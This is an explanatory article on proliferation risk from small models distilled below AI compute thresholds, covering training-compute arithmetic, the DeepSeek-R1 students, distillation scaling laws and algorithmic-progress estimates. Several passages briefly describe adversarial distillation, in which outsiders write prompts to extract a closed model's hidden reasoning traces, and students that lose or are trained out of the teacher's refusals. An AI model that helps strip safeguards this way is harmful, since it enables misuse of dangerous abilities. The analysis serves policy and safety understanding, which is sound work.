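# Proliferation risk from capable small AI models distilled below compute thresholds

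## Training compute, thresholds and distillation

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how much computation was used to train an AI model. Developers whose models exceed it have duties that mostly don't apply below it, such as testing for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. The European Union and three American states have passed rules that use such thresholds.

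Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities with a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher, so it can be more capable than its own training compute would suggest. This raises the question of whether dangerous abilities, above all help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, could spread through small models that no threshold covers. California's legislators considered this possibility when they passed SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, in September 2025. The statute's opening findings, reproduced in the document archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation.

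Discussions of such models tend to conflate three properties: being small enough to run on modest hardware, being cheap to train, and having open weights. A model has open weights if its developer has published the learned numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download and modify it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, had open weights and cost a moderate amount to train, but it needs a server full of specialised chips to run. One of the smaller models distilled from it fits on a single consumer graphics card when compressed, but took slightly more computation to train than R1 did.

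### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform in training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For language models there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. The estimate leaves out some work, notably the comparisons between distant tokens in a long text, but it is close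 enough to tell which side of a threshold a model is on when the two differ by a factor of ten.

Many recent models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, N should include only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which about 37 billion are active. Using the total would put R1's training compute at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold, when the correct figure is about a third of the threshold.

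Regulators count the operations used in training because of scaling laws, the observed regularities that link a model's performance to the compute, data and parameters that went into it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a version in which a model's error in predicting text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. On that curve, about 14% more compute reduces the error by 2%, and ten times the compute reduces it by about 29%. Prediction error falls smoothly, but the curve does not show at what point a model becomes able to do a particular thing, such as finding a flaw in a laboratory protocol, so compute can serve only as a first filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes compute as the usual initial metric for picking out models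 that deserve a closer look.

A compute threshold can also be applied before training starts, because developers book their chips long in advance and know by then whether a model will cross it. The EU's lawmakers relied on this when they required early notification. Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and their results depend on how much effort the testers make. A compute threshold also leaves most developers unaffected. By Pistillo and Villalobos's count, around 20 models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model was above 10^26.

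The main objection to compute thresholds is that they measure an input rather than a model's risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised it in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, asking whether the law should look at a model's cost and computing operations or at its actual risks. Pistillo and Villalobos defend thresholds, but they list four ways to gain ability without adding much compute that counts toward them. A developer can fine-tune a model heavily (train it further on selected data), reuse an existing model through distillation or similar methods, grow a large model out of a small one, or use more computation on each answer. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about 100 times the training compute, and that the trade-off extends further in mathematics and coding. The evidence they plot comes from models that produced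 many answers and kept the best, so the ratios are only a rough guide to models like R1, which write out a long reasoning trace before answering. Those models also gain ability from more computation per answer, which the thresholds don't count.

### The thresholds in late 2026

- **European Union, 10^25 FLOP.** Under Article 51 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model presumptively poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes this figure. The duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission can change the number, and it can also designate a model that lies below it.
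- **California, 10^26.** SB 53 went into effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Starting by January 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether to update the definitions.
- **New York, 10^26.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register by that date, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
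- **Illinois, 10^26.** The state's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue line for its heavier duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its audit rules follow a year later.
- **United States, federal: none.** President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting line at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

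As of September 1, 2026, Congress had not replaced the order with a comprehensive framework (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). The state thresholds may not last. Later in September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block models it considers unsafe.

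The American states' threshold is ten times Europe's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold but below the American one. The phrase "below the threshold" is therefore ambiguous unless the jurisdiction is specified.

The laws agree more closely on which compute to count. The California statute and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act share a clause that counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The EU's Recital 111 also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. None of these texts specifies how to treat the compute used to train a teacher model. New York's legislature had instead covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the March amendments removed that clause (Cooley, *New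 York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

### Two forms of distillation

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000 tokens. A separate procedure then picks one. Both forms of distillation are based on this process.

In the older form, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google made popular in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher is given "Swallow the tablets with" and assigns 70% to "water", 20% to "food" and 5% to "milk". The trainer adjusts the student until its own probabilities are close to these. To do this, the trainer minimises the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens in the vocabulary, at every position in the text, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Each position carries a lot of information,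 since the probabilities of the less likely tokens show how the teacher ranks the alternatives. But the trainer needs the full list of probabilities, which normally means having the teacher's weights, and the comparison is simplest when the two models cut text into the same tokens.

The newer form doesn't use the teacher's list of probabilities. The trainer collects text that the teacher wrote and fine-tunes the student on it, as one would on human text. At each position the student gets a penalty of −log(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token the teacher chose. If the teacher chose "water", the student gets no direct sign that "food" was a good second choice. Over many samples, however, "food" will come up about a fifth of the time, and the average penalty will equal the one in the probability-matching form plus a constant that the student cannot affect. Fine-tuning on text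 therefore trains the student towards the same target with more noise, some of which can be offset by using more text.

Access to a teacher model's outputs is enough to distil it. Anyone who can question the teacher and save its replies can build a training set, and so can anyone who downloads replies that somebody else saved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), on what it calls adversarial distillation, distinguishes companies distilling their own models, which can use the models' internal probabilities and activations, from outsiders distilling a closed model against its developer's terms, who usually have only the outputs. The outsiders' results depend on how many outputs they can collect and how much compute they have for training. Reasoning traces are the most valuable outputs because they contain every step of a solution, not just the answer. Developers of closed models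 usually hide the full traces for this reason, and outsiders write prompts to extract them.

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that skills can pass to the student without the teacher's safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. The Forum is an industry body whose members sell access to teacher models, so they have a commercial reason to oppose copying as well as a safety one. The mechanism is still real, because a student trained on the teacher's answers to coding questions gains coding skill, and its developer doesn't need to collect the teacher's refusals.

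Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces training compute by up to about ten times. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models, or students, matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a saving of two and a half times. MiniMA, a student of one of Meta's Llama models, took 50 times less compute. They also cite TinyBERT, which was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that figure measures model size rather than training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that none of these experiments was designed to measure compute savings. Their estimate is best read as a round number within a wide range, and it excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

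### The arithmetic of the DeepSeek-R1 family

DeepSeek made R1 by training its own base model, V3, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It then used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six existing open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Because DeepSeek owned R1, it could have tried to train the smaller models to match R1's output probabilities. Instead it fine-tuned them on text, a method open to any outsider. The 32-billion-parameter model trained this way beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics benchmarks.

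The inputs for the formula come from the developers' own technical reports and model cards.

| Model or step | N (billions) | D (trillions of tokens) | 6 × N × D (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: V3, the base of R1 | 37 (active) | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before distillation | 32.5 | 18 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before distillation | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
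| Distillation step for the 32B student, at most | 32.5 | 0.08 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.15% |

The last row is a deliberately high estimate, which assumes that every one of the 800,000 examples filled the 32,768-token limit and that DeepSeek trained on the whole set three times. Real examples were mostly shorter. Even on this estimate, the distillation step used less than half a per cent of the compute that Alibaba had used to train the base model. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip, that is about 11,000 chip-hours, or less than two days on 256 chips.

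The teacher's row leaves out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for that work and 2.8 million for V3, so including it would add roughly 5%. The V3 figure of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is consistent with the reported pre-training hours. It implies that each chip ran at about a third of its 16-bit peak speed, which is ordinary for a large training run.

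The 70-billion-parameter Llama student's base model is closer to the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The formula puts its training compute at 6.3 × 10^24, but that margin is too small to rely on. Meta reported 7 million chip-hours for the model, and if the chips ran at about 40% of peak, as Meta says they did for its largest model, the total would be close to 10^25. The four smaller students come out lower than the 32-billion-parameter one, and the whole family is far below the American thresholds of 10^26.

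The 32-billion-parameter student runs on hardware that a hobbyist can buy, but it took slightly more total compute to train than its teacher. This is because Alibaba trained the student's base model, which has about as many active parameters as V3, on more text than was used for V3. The distillation itself took little compute because Alibaba had already trained the base model and published its weights. Someone who wants to repeat the process needs both a teacher to query and a good open model to start from.

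The R1 family is therefore not an example of evasion, because distillation can only evade a threshold if the teacher is above it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a hypothetical company that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a distilled student that falls below the threshold. DeepSeek's teacher was at about a third of the lowest threshold, and DeepSeek published it openly. Adding the teacher's entire training run to the Qwen student's would still give only 6.8 × 10^24. The case does show that a few days of fine-tuning on text can transfer a good part of a strong model's reasoning ability to a much smaller one. With a teacher at 10^26 or more, the same procedure would produce the situation that lawmakers worry about.

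### From a distilled model to a danger

A capable small model endangers the public only if several separate conditions hold. People often present evidence for one of them as if it established the rest.

- The student has the dangerous ability. High marks in mathematics do not settle this. Someone has to test it on biological or cyber tasks, and compare the results with the teacher's and with what a person could do without it.
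- It is cheap to run. The relevant figure is the cost of a finished task on hardware that many people can get, including the long reasoning traces that such models write.
- Its weights are released. This is a matter of record for models that developers publish, and less so for stolen or leaked ones.
- Its safeguards fail. Researchers can check by asking the student for things that the teacher refuses, both as released and after a user has tried to train the refusals away.
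- Nobody can track it. The test is whether a regulator, a hosting site or an investigator can find out who holds copies, and which models descend from which.

Releasing a model's weights goes a long way towards making both safeguards fail and tracking impossible, because users can then run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can copy it without leaving a record. Release does not create the dangerous ability, so a student model that cannot help with a weapon adds nothing to the weapons risk however many people download it. A more capable student that can help may still do little harm if its developer keeps the weights and monitors how customers use it.

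## Theories of how cheaper training spreads capabilities

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and developers find better methods and data. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a simple model of how dangerous abilities spread. In the basic version of the model, every developer trains from scratch, so it does not account for distillation.

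### Access and performance effects

A developer in this model spends i dollars on training, which buys b = f_h(i) operations and produces an AI model with performance p = f_a(b). Better chips raise f_h over time, and better algorithms raise f_a. The price of any given performance therefore falls, so more people can afford it (the access effect). Any given budget also yields more performance, so whoever spends most keeps reaching new levels first (the performance effect).

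Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers whose budgets stay constant: a large investor, a smaller company and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some dangerous ability, X. At time 1, the large investor's models cross the performance level at which X appears. The company gets there at time 2 and the individual at time 3. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, presents a version in which the large investor has already reached a more dangerous ability, Y, by the time the company has X. The large investor keeps its lead throughout, but all three developers eventually have X.

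Pilz and colleagues focus their policy advice on what they call the critical period, between the leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its arrival in malicious or careless hands. They advise governments to make the largest developers test for new dangers, which mostly appear there first, and share the results so that everyone can prepare before the period ends. Leading developers could use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Governments could control laboratory equipment and have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. If attackers would keep the advantage even with these measures, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of the capability.

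The model makes three simplifying assumptions, which the paper relaxes. The first is that budgets stay constant, but AI companies' investment rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the leaders, which widens their advantage. The second is that developers share every improvement, but the leaders increasingly keep theirs secret. The third is that people can use only models they trained themselves. This assumption makes the model overestimate how long the critical period lasts, because the period ends at once if the leader publishes its weights or someone steals them.

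Specialised models can be an exception to the rule that the developer that spends the most on training encounters each danger first. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 operations to train by Pilz and colleagues' figures, and similar biological tools could help someone make weapons. Every compute threshold in force is far higher than that.

### What distillation changes

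Distillation lets a developer benefit from training that somebody else paid for. How much it saves is the subject of a large set of experiments by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities from the beginning of their training. The results fit a formula of this shape to within about 1%:

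student loss = teacher loss + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Loss is the prediction error, so lower is better. N and D are the student's numbers of parameters and training tokens, and A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. The factor g grows as the teacher gets stronger relative to what the student could learn on its own. The teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time works as well as a large one with the same loss.

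The formula also accounts for the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher produces a worse student. As the teacher improves, the first term falls but g rises, because the student has more trouble imitating it. In an invented example, a teacher with a loss of 2.5 produces a student at 2.7, but a better teacher with a loss of 2.3 produces a student at 2.8, because g has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. Busbridge and colleagues found that the best teacher for a student gets stronger as the student gets larger, so a small model doesn't automatically gain when the frontier advances. The gap is easy to work around, though, as long as weaker teachers remain available. Researchers have also seen signs of the capacity gap in students trained on reasoning traces.

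Whether distillation saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. The full bill has three parts, here with the rough rule from the previous section:

- training the student, about 6 × N × D;
- running the teacher over the student's text, about 2 × (teacher's parameters) × D;
- training the teacher, about 6 × (teacher's parameters) × (teacher's tokens).

If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up. If the developer must also train the teacher, and wants only one student, ordinary training gives the better model at every compute budget Busbridge and colleagues considered. Running a 100-billion-parameter teacher to train an 8-billion-parameter student takes about four times as much compute as training the student itself, unless someone has saved the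 teacher's outputs from an earlier use.

Distillation transfers ability from a developer who has trained a capable model to one who hasn't, without reducing the total compute needed to create that ability. The thresholds described earlier don't clearly count the compute used to train the original model. In the terms of Pilz and colleagues, distillation adds to the access effect but does little for the performance effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a similar point in a note. If the largest existing model took 10^25 operations to train, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it can't make a new 10^25 model more capable than the existing one.

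The fitted constants in these laws probably don't apply to models like the DeepSeek-R1 students, but the method of accounting for compute does. Busbridge and colleagues measured prediction error on ordinary web text, using students that had full access to the teacher's probabilities, whereas DeepSeek fine-tuned its students on written reasoning.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, introduced the usual way of measuring progress in training methods, which is how much less compute it takes to match an old result. Matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), such an estimate can change about tenfold depending on whether the target is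 easy or difficult.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from the research group Epoch AI with two co-authors from Google DeepMind, estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute a language model needs to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each model, and assumed that C = k × log(F) + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, which gave an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That rise offsets a fall of 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, in the natural logarithm of F, which is a reduction in compute of e^1.77, or about six times. The estimate is very sensitive to k, and using each Llama generation separately gives results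 from 1 to 50 times a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure and was debated at length on the forum LessWrong. Its simpler method is to fit a line, for each level on an index of ten benchmarks, through the models that successively set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. By this estimate, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold in a weighted average.

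The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled because they wanted to measure how much improved methods contribute at the frontier, while MIRI included them to measure how quickly others catch up. MIRI's data also cover only 2023 to 2025, when reasoning models arrived, and training totals exclude the extra computation those models use for each answer.

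Noise explains much of the remaining gap between the estimates. One level in MIRI's data shows a decline of about 30,000 times a year, and excluding it lowers the weighted average to around 25. Ho and colleagues used a similar method as a check and got about 10, with a range from 2 to 400. The two sides were closer still when they forecast a particular case. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. MIRI's analyst expected that a year later a model could match its score with a twentieth of that compute. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the six-times estimate, expected about a thirteenth, but warned that the index would overstate real progress.

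In the Epoch AI essay, published in February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of the six-times estimate, gave a personal best guess that training efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Algorithms alone are hard to credit for that rate, because six years of it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and the two have fairly similar designs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, excluding the Transformer design itself and one correction to how developers set model size. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including text written by stronger models. Ho also gives considerable weight to data and distillation, and points out that a student model looks more efficient than it is when the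 teacher's compute isn't counted.

That omission is appropriate when estimating what a threshold will cover, because regulators would probably make it too. MIRI's question is therefore more relevant to thresholds, even if 60 is likely too high an answer. The lower figure better estimates what would happen if nobody distilled, but it is imperfect because developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

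If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log(10)/log(r) years. Suppose a developer first reaches some ability with 10^26 operations, the American threshold. The table gives the time until the same ability needs 10^25, the European threshold, and 10^23, which takes about 70,000 hours on one H100 chip, or 11 days on 256 of them.

| Yearly decline | Source of the rate | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^23 |
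|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Epoch AI's older estimate, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 10× | Anson Ho's personal best guess | 12 months | 3.0 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 1.7 years |

These are dates when somebody could train such a model, if the rate holds and they have the best methods. The measured lag between frontier models and small ones is a separate quantity. It is also unclear what "the same ability" means. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), observes that the old Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the far better Qwen3 does. Developers improve the skills that people measure, so a general benchmark index could rise faster or slower than a dangerous skill.

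The last column is the least certain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations one at a time and found that many of the largest gains appear only in large training runs. At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year, whereas an earlier estimate put the overall improvement at 22,000-fold. Their experiments were tiny by current standards, so they provide little direct evidence about the step from 10^26 to 10^25. But if their findings are right, better algorithms help a company with a large cluster much more than an individual with a few chips, who is more likely to get a dangerous ability from a downloaded or distilled model.

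### Fixed thresholds and a moving frontier

A fixed threshold eventually stops covering a given ability even if nobody distils. At the slowest rate in the table, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today drops below the European threshold in just over two years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers what this means for governments that might want to stop dangerous training altogether. They would have to keep lowering the threshold. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 would have to reach 4.6 × 10^22 after three years to cover the same abilities, and it would then also cover many harmless models. Barnett argues that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

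The same threshold can continue to cover the newest models because leading developers keep spending. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also reports strong evidence that progress at the frontier has accelerated on three of four measures. A fixed threshold can therefore let governments see each new danger early, as Pilz and colleagues want, but it can't stop that danger from spreading beyond the developers it covers.

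Cheaper training is only one of the ways around such a line. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, groups five under the acronym SHADOW:

- **Small models** need too little compute to trigger the rules, and many more people can afford to train them.
- **Hidden models** escape oversight because they are below the threshold, because their developer fails to report them properly, or because they come from another jurisdiction.
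- **Augmented models** gain abilities after training through clever prompts, added tools or fine-tuning. Kembery calls the instructions for doing this "capability keys", since people can pass them around online.
- **Decentralised processes** spread training over many scattered machines that no regulator watches.
- **Open-Weight models** save their users the cost of training altogether.

Kembery expects these routes to reinforce one another. A "slipstream effect" would arise if stronger frontier models helped researchers find more efficient algorithms or supplied training data for smaller models, so that progress at the frontier lowered the compute needed for less advanced models. This account describes what could happen rather than forecasting it, and the routes were at very different stages when Kembery wrote. Open-weight models already rivaled some closed ones, while Akash, a decentralised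 computing market, offered only 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

Kembery suggests thinking of a high water mark instead of a frontier, since every model below the mark remains usable. Whether that matters depends on the kind of harm. An old model's ability to find software flaws becomes less valuable once a newer model has found the same flaws and people have installed the fixes. The old model can still be used for fraud or hacking against anyone who hasn't updated their defences. Its help with a pathogen is worse, because the existence of a smarter model doesn't make the pathogen any less deadly. Reducing that danger would take a vaccine, a treatment or a barrier such as DNA screening, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for an agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

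The leaders' advantage shrinks further where performance has a ceiling, because once a model gives all the help a task requires, a better model adds nothing and everyone else catches up. Defenders may still be able to run many more copies than an attacker, which helps with monitoring networks but much less with producing vaccines. MIRI's and Epoch AI's rates imply that the compute requirement falls tenfold in seven to fifteen months. Many software companies can patch a flaw in that time, but new laws on DNA suppliers or stockpiles of a new vaccine usually take longer. A distiller with access to the leader's model doesn't have to wait for the compute requirement to fall.

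## Experiments on what a small model learns from a large one

A developer who can query a strong model can immediately train a student model on its answers. How much of the strong model's ability the student gains must be measured by experiment, and the best-documented case is DeepSeek's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the teacher model. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes the six students in detail.

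### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek's training set contained 804,745 examples. About 49% were mathematics problems, 26% were programming tasks, 22% were general requests such as creative writing and role-play, and science and logic made up just over 1% each. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained each student on the full set two or three times. The fine-tuning therefore used about a sixth of the compute in the deliberately high estimate given earlier. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it thought this could improve them substantially.

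The table gives scores on three tests. AIME 2024 is an American high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and checks the model's code by running it. All the scores are "pass@1", the percentage of problems the model gets right in one attempt. To reduce the effect of luck, DeepSeek averaged the results of 64 attempts at each problem on the first two tests and 8 on the third.

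| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 60.0 | 53.8 |

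The 32-billion-parameter student beats o1-mini on all three tests, but its lead in mathematics may be smaller than it looks. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists o1-mini's score on AIME 2024 as 70.0, not 63.6. That would reduce the student's lead to two or three points, which means little in a contest with only 30 problems.

A student's raw score on GPQA overstates what it learned, because random guessing gets about 25%. With that 25% subtracted from both models' scores, the 32-billion-parameter student keeps about 80% of R1's score in science, compared with 91% in mathematics, where guessing is nearly useless. The difference is larger for the 7-billion-parameter student, which keeps 52% in science and 70% in mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter student keeps about 87% in both, which is better than the 32-billion-parameter student in science and slightly worse in mathematics,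 even though both learned from the same examples. Science questions require more stored facts than contest mathematics does, and a larger model has more room for them.

These results could also be partly due to the models having already seen some of the test problems. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but it acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. DeepSeek also had no control over what Alibaba and Meta used to train the students' base models. R1, the teacher, solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 contest, which took place after its release, so memory can't explain most of its score.

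### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The developer of a small model could instead train it by trial and error, as DeepSeek did with R1. DeepSeek tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems in mathematics, programming or science, and received a reward for the correct ones. Training lasted more than 10,000 steps, during which the model wrote over five million answers.

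| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scores 25.6 points higher than the other model on AIME when each gets one attempt per problem (pass@1). The second column gives majority scores, for which each model answers every problem 64 times and its most common answer counts. The gap there is 23.3 points. Accounts of this experiment sometimes mix the two measures. Comparing the distilled model's majority score with the other model's pass@1 score inflates the gap to 36 points, and the reverse comparison shrinks it to 13.

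The way reinforcement learning assigns credit helps explain the result. DeepSeek's method compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here r is the answer's reward, and training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and that correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing about solving that problem. This often happens when a weak model attempts hard problems. A distilled student gets a worked solution from the teacher for each problem, with guidance at every token, so it can learn from problems it could never have solved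 alone.

DeepSeek's early failures fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in a 7-billion-parameter model or in a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It did work in a later run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version of that model. The 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

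The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which is fair for a developer who downloads R1 but not for the field as a whole. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation and reinforcement learning can also be combined. DeepSeek stopped after fine-tuning its students, so their scores are probably lower than the same base models could reach with further training.

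### How few examples are enough

Most of the improvement takes far fewer than 800,000 examples. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 answer each once. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on all the answers, including the 15% that were wrong. They compared the result with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

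| Test (average over repeated attempts) | Base model | Three reinforcement-learning models | Distilled on 920 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 27.3 to 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 10.2 to 33.3 | 50.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 48.4 to 57.7 | 60.0 |

The fine-tuning took less than three hours on 16 chips. Hu and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning at this size typically needs more than 64 chips for more than 48 hours, which is over 60 times as many chip-hours. Their training problems came from earlier years of AIME, the contest used as the main test. This probably helped, but some of the competing models had also trained on old AIME problems.

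The distilled model's advantage is much smaller in science, where it leads the best of the other three by 2.3 points. Its 25-point gain over the base model on GPQA probably overstates its improvement, because a base model without chat training often fails to answer in the expected form. Muennighoff and colleagues list Alibaba's chat version of the same model at 49.0, so training on 920 mathematics problems probably added closer to 11 points of real ability in science.

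Hu and colleagues also found that the student, like R1, used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which were almost absent from the base model's answers. These words usually mark a point where the model checks its work or tries another approach. When the researchers blocked a list of such words, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2 to 50.3, about level with the best reinforcement-learning model. In some answers the student switched to Chinese and expressed the same doubts, which suggests that it had learned the habit of changing course as well as the vocabulary.

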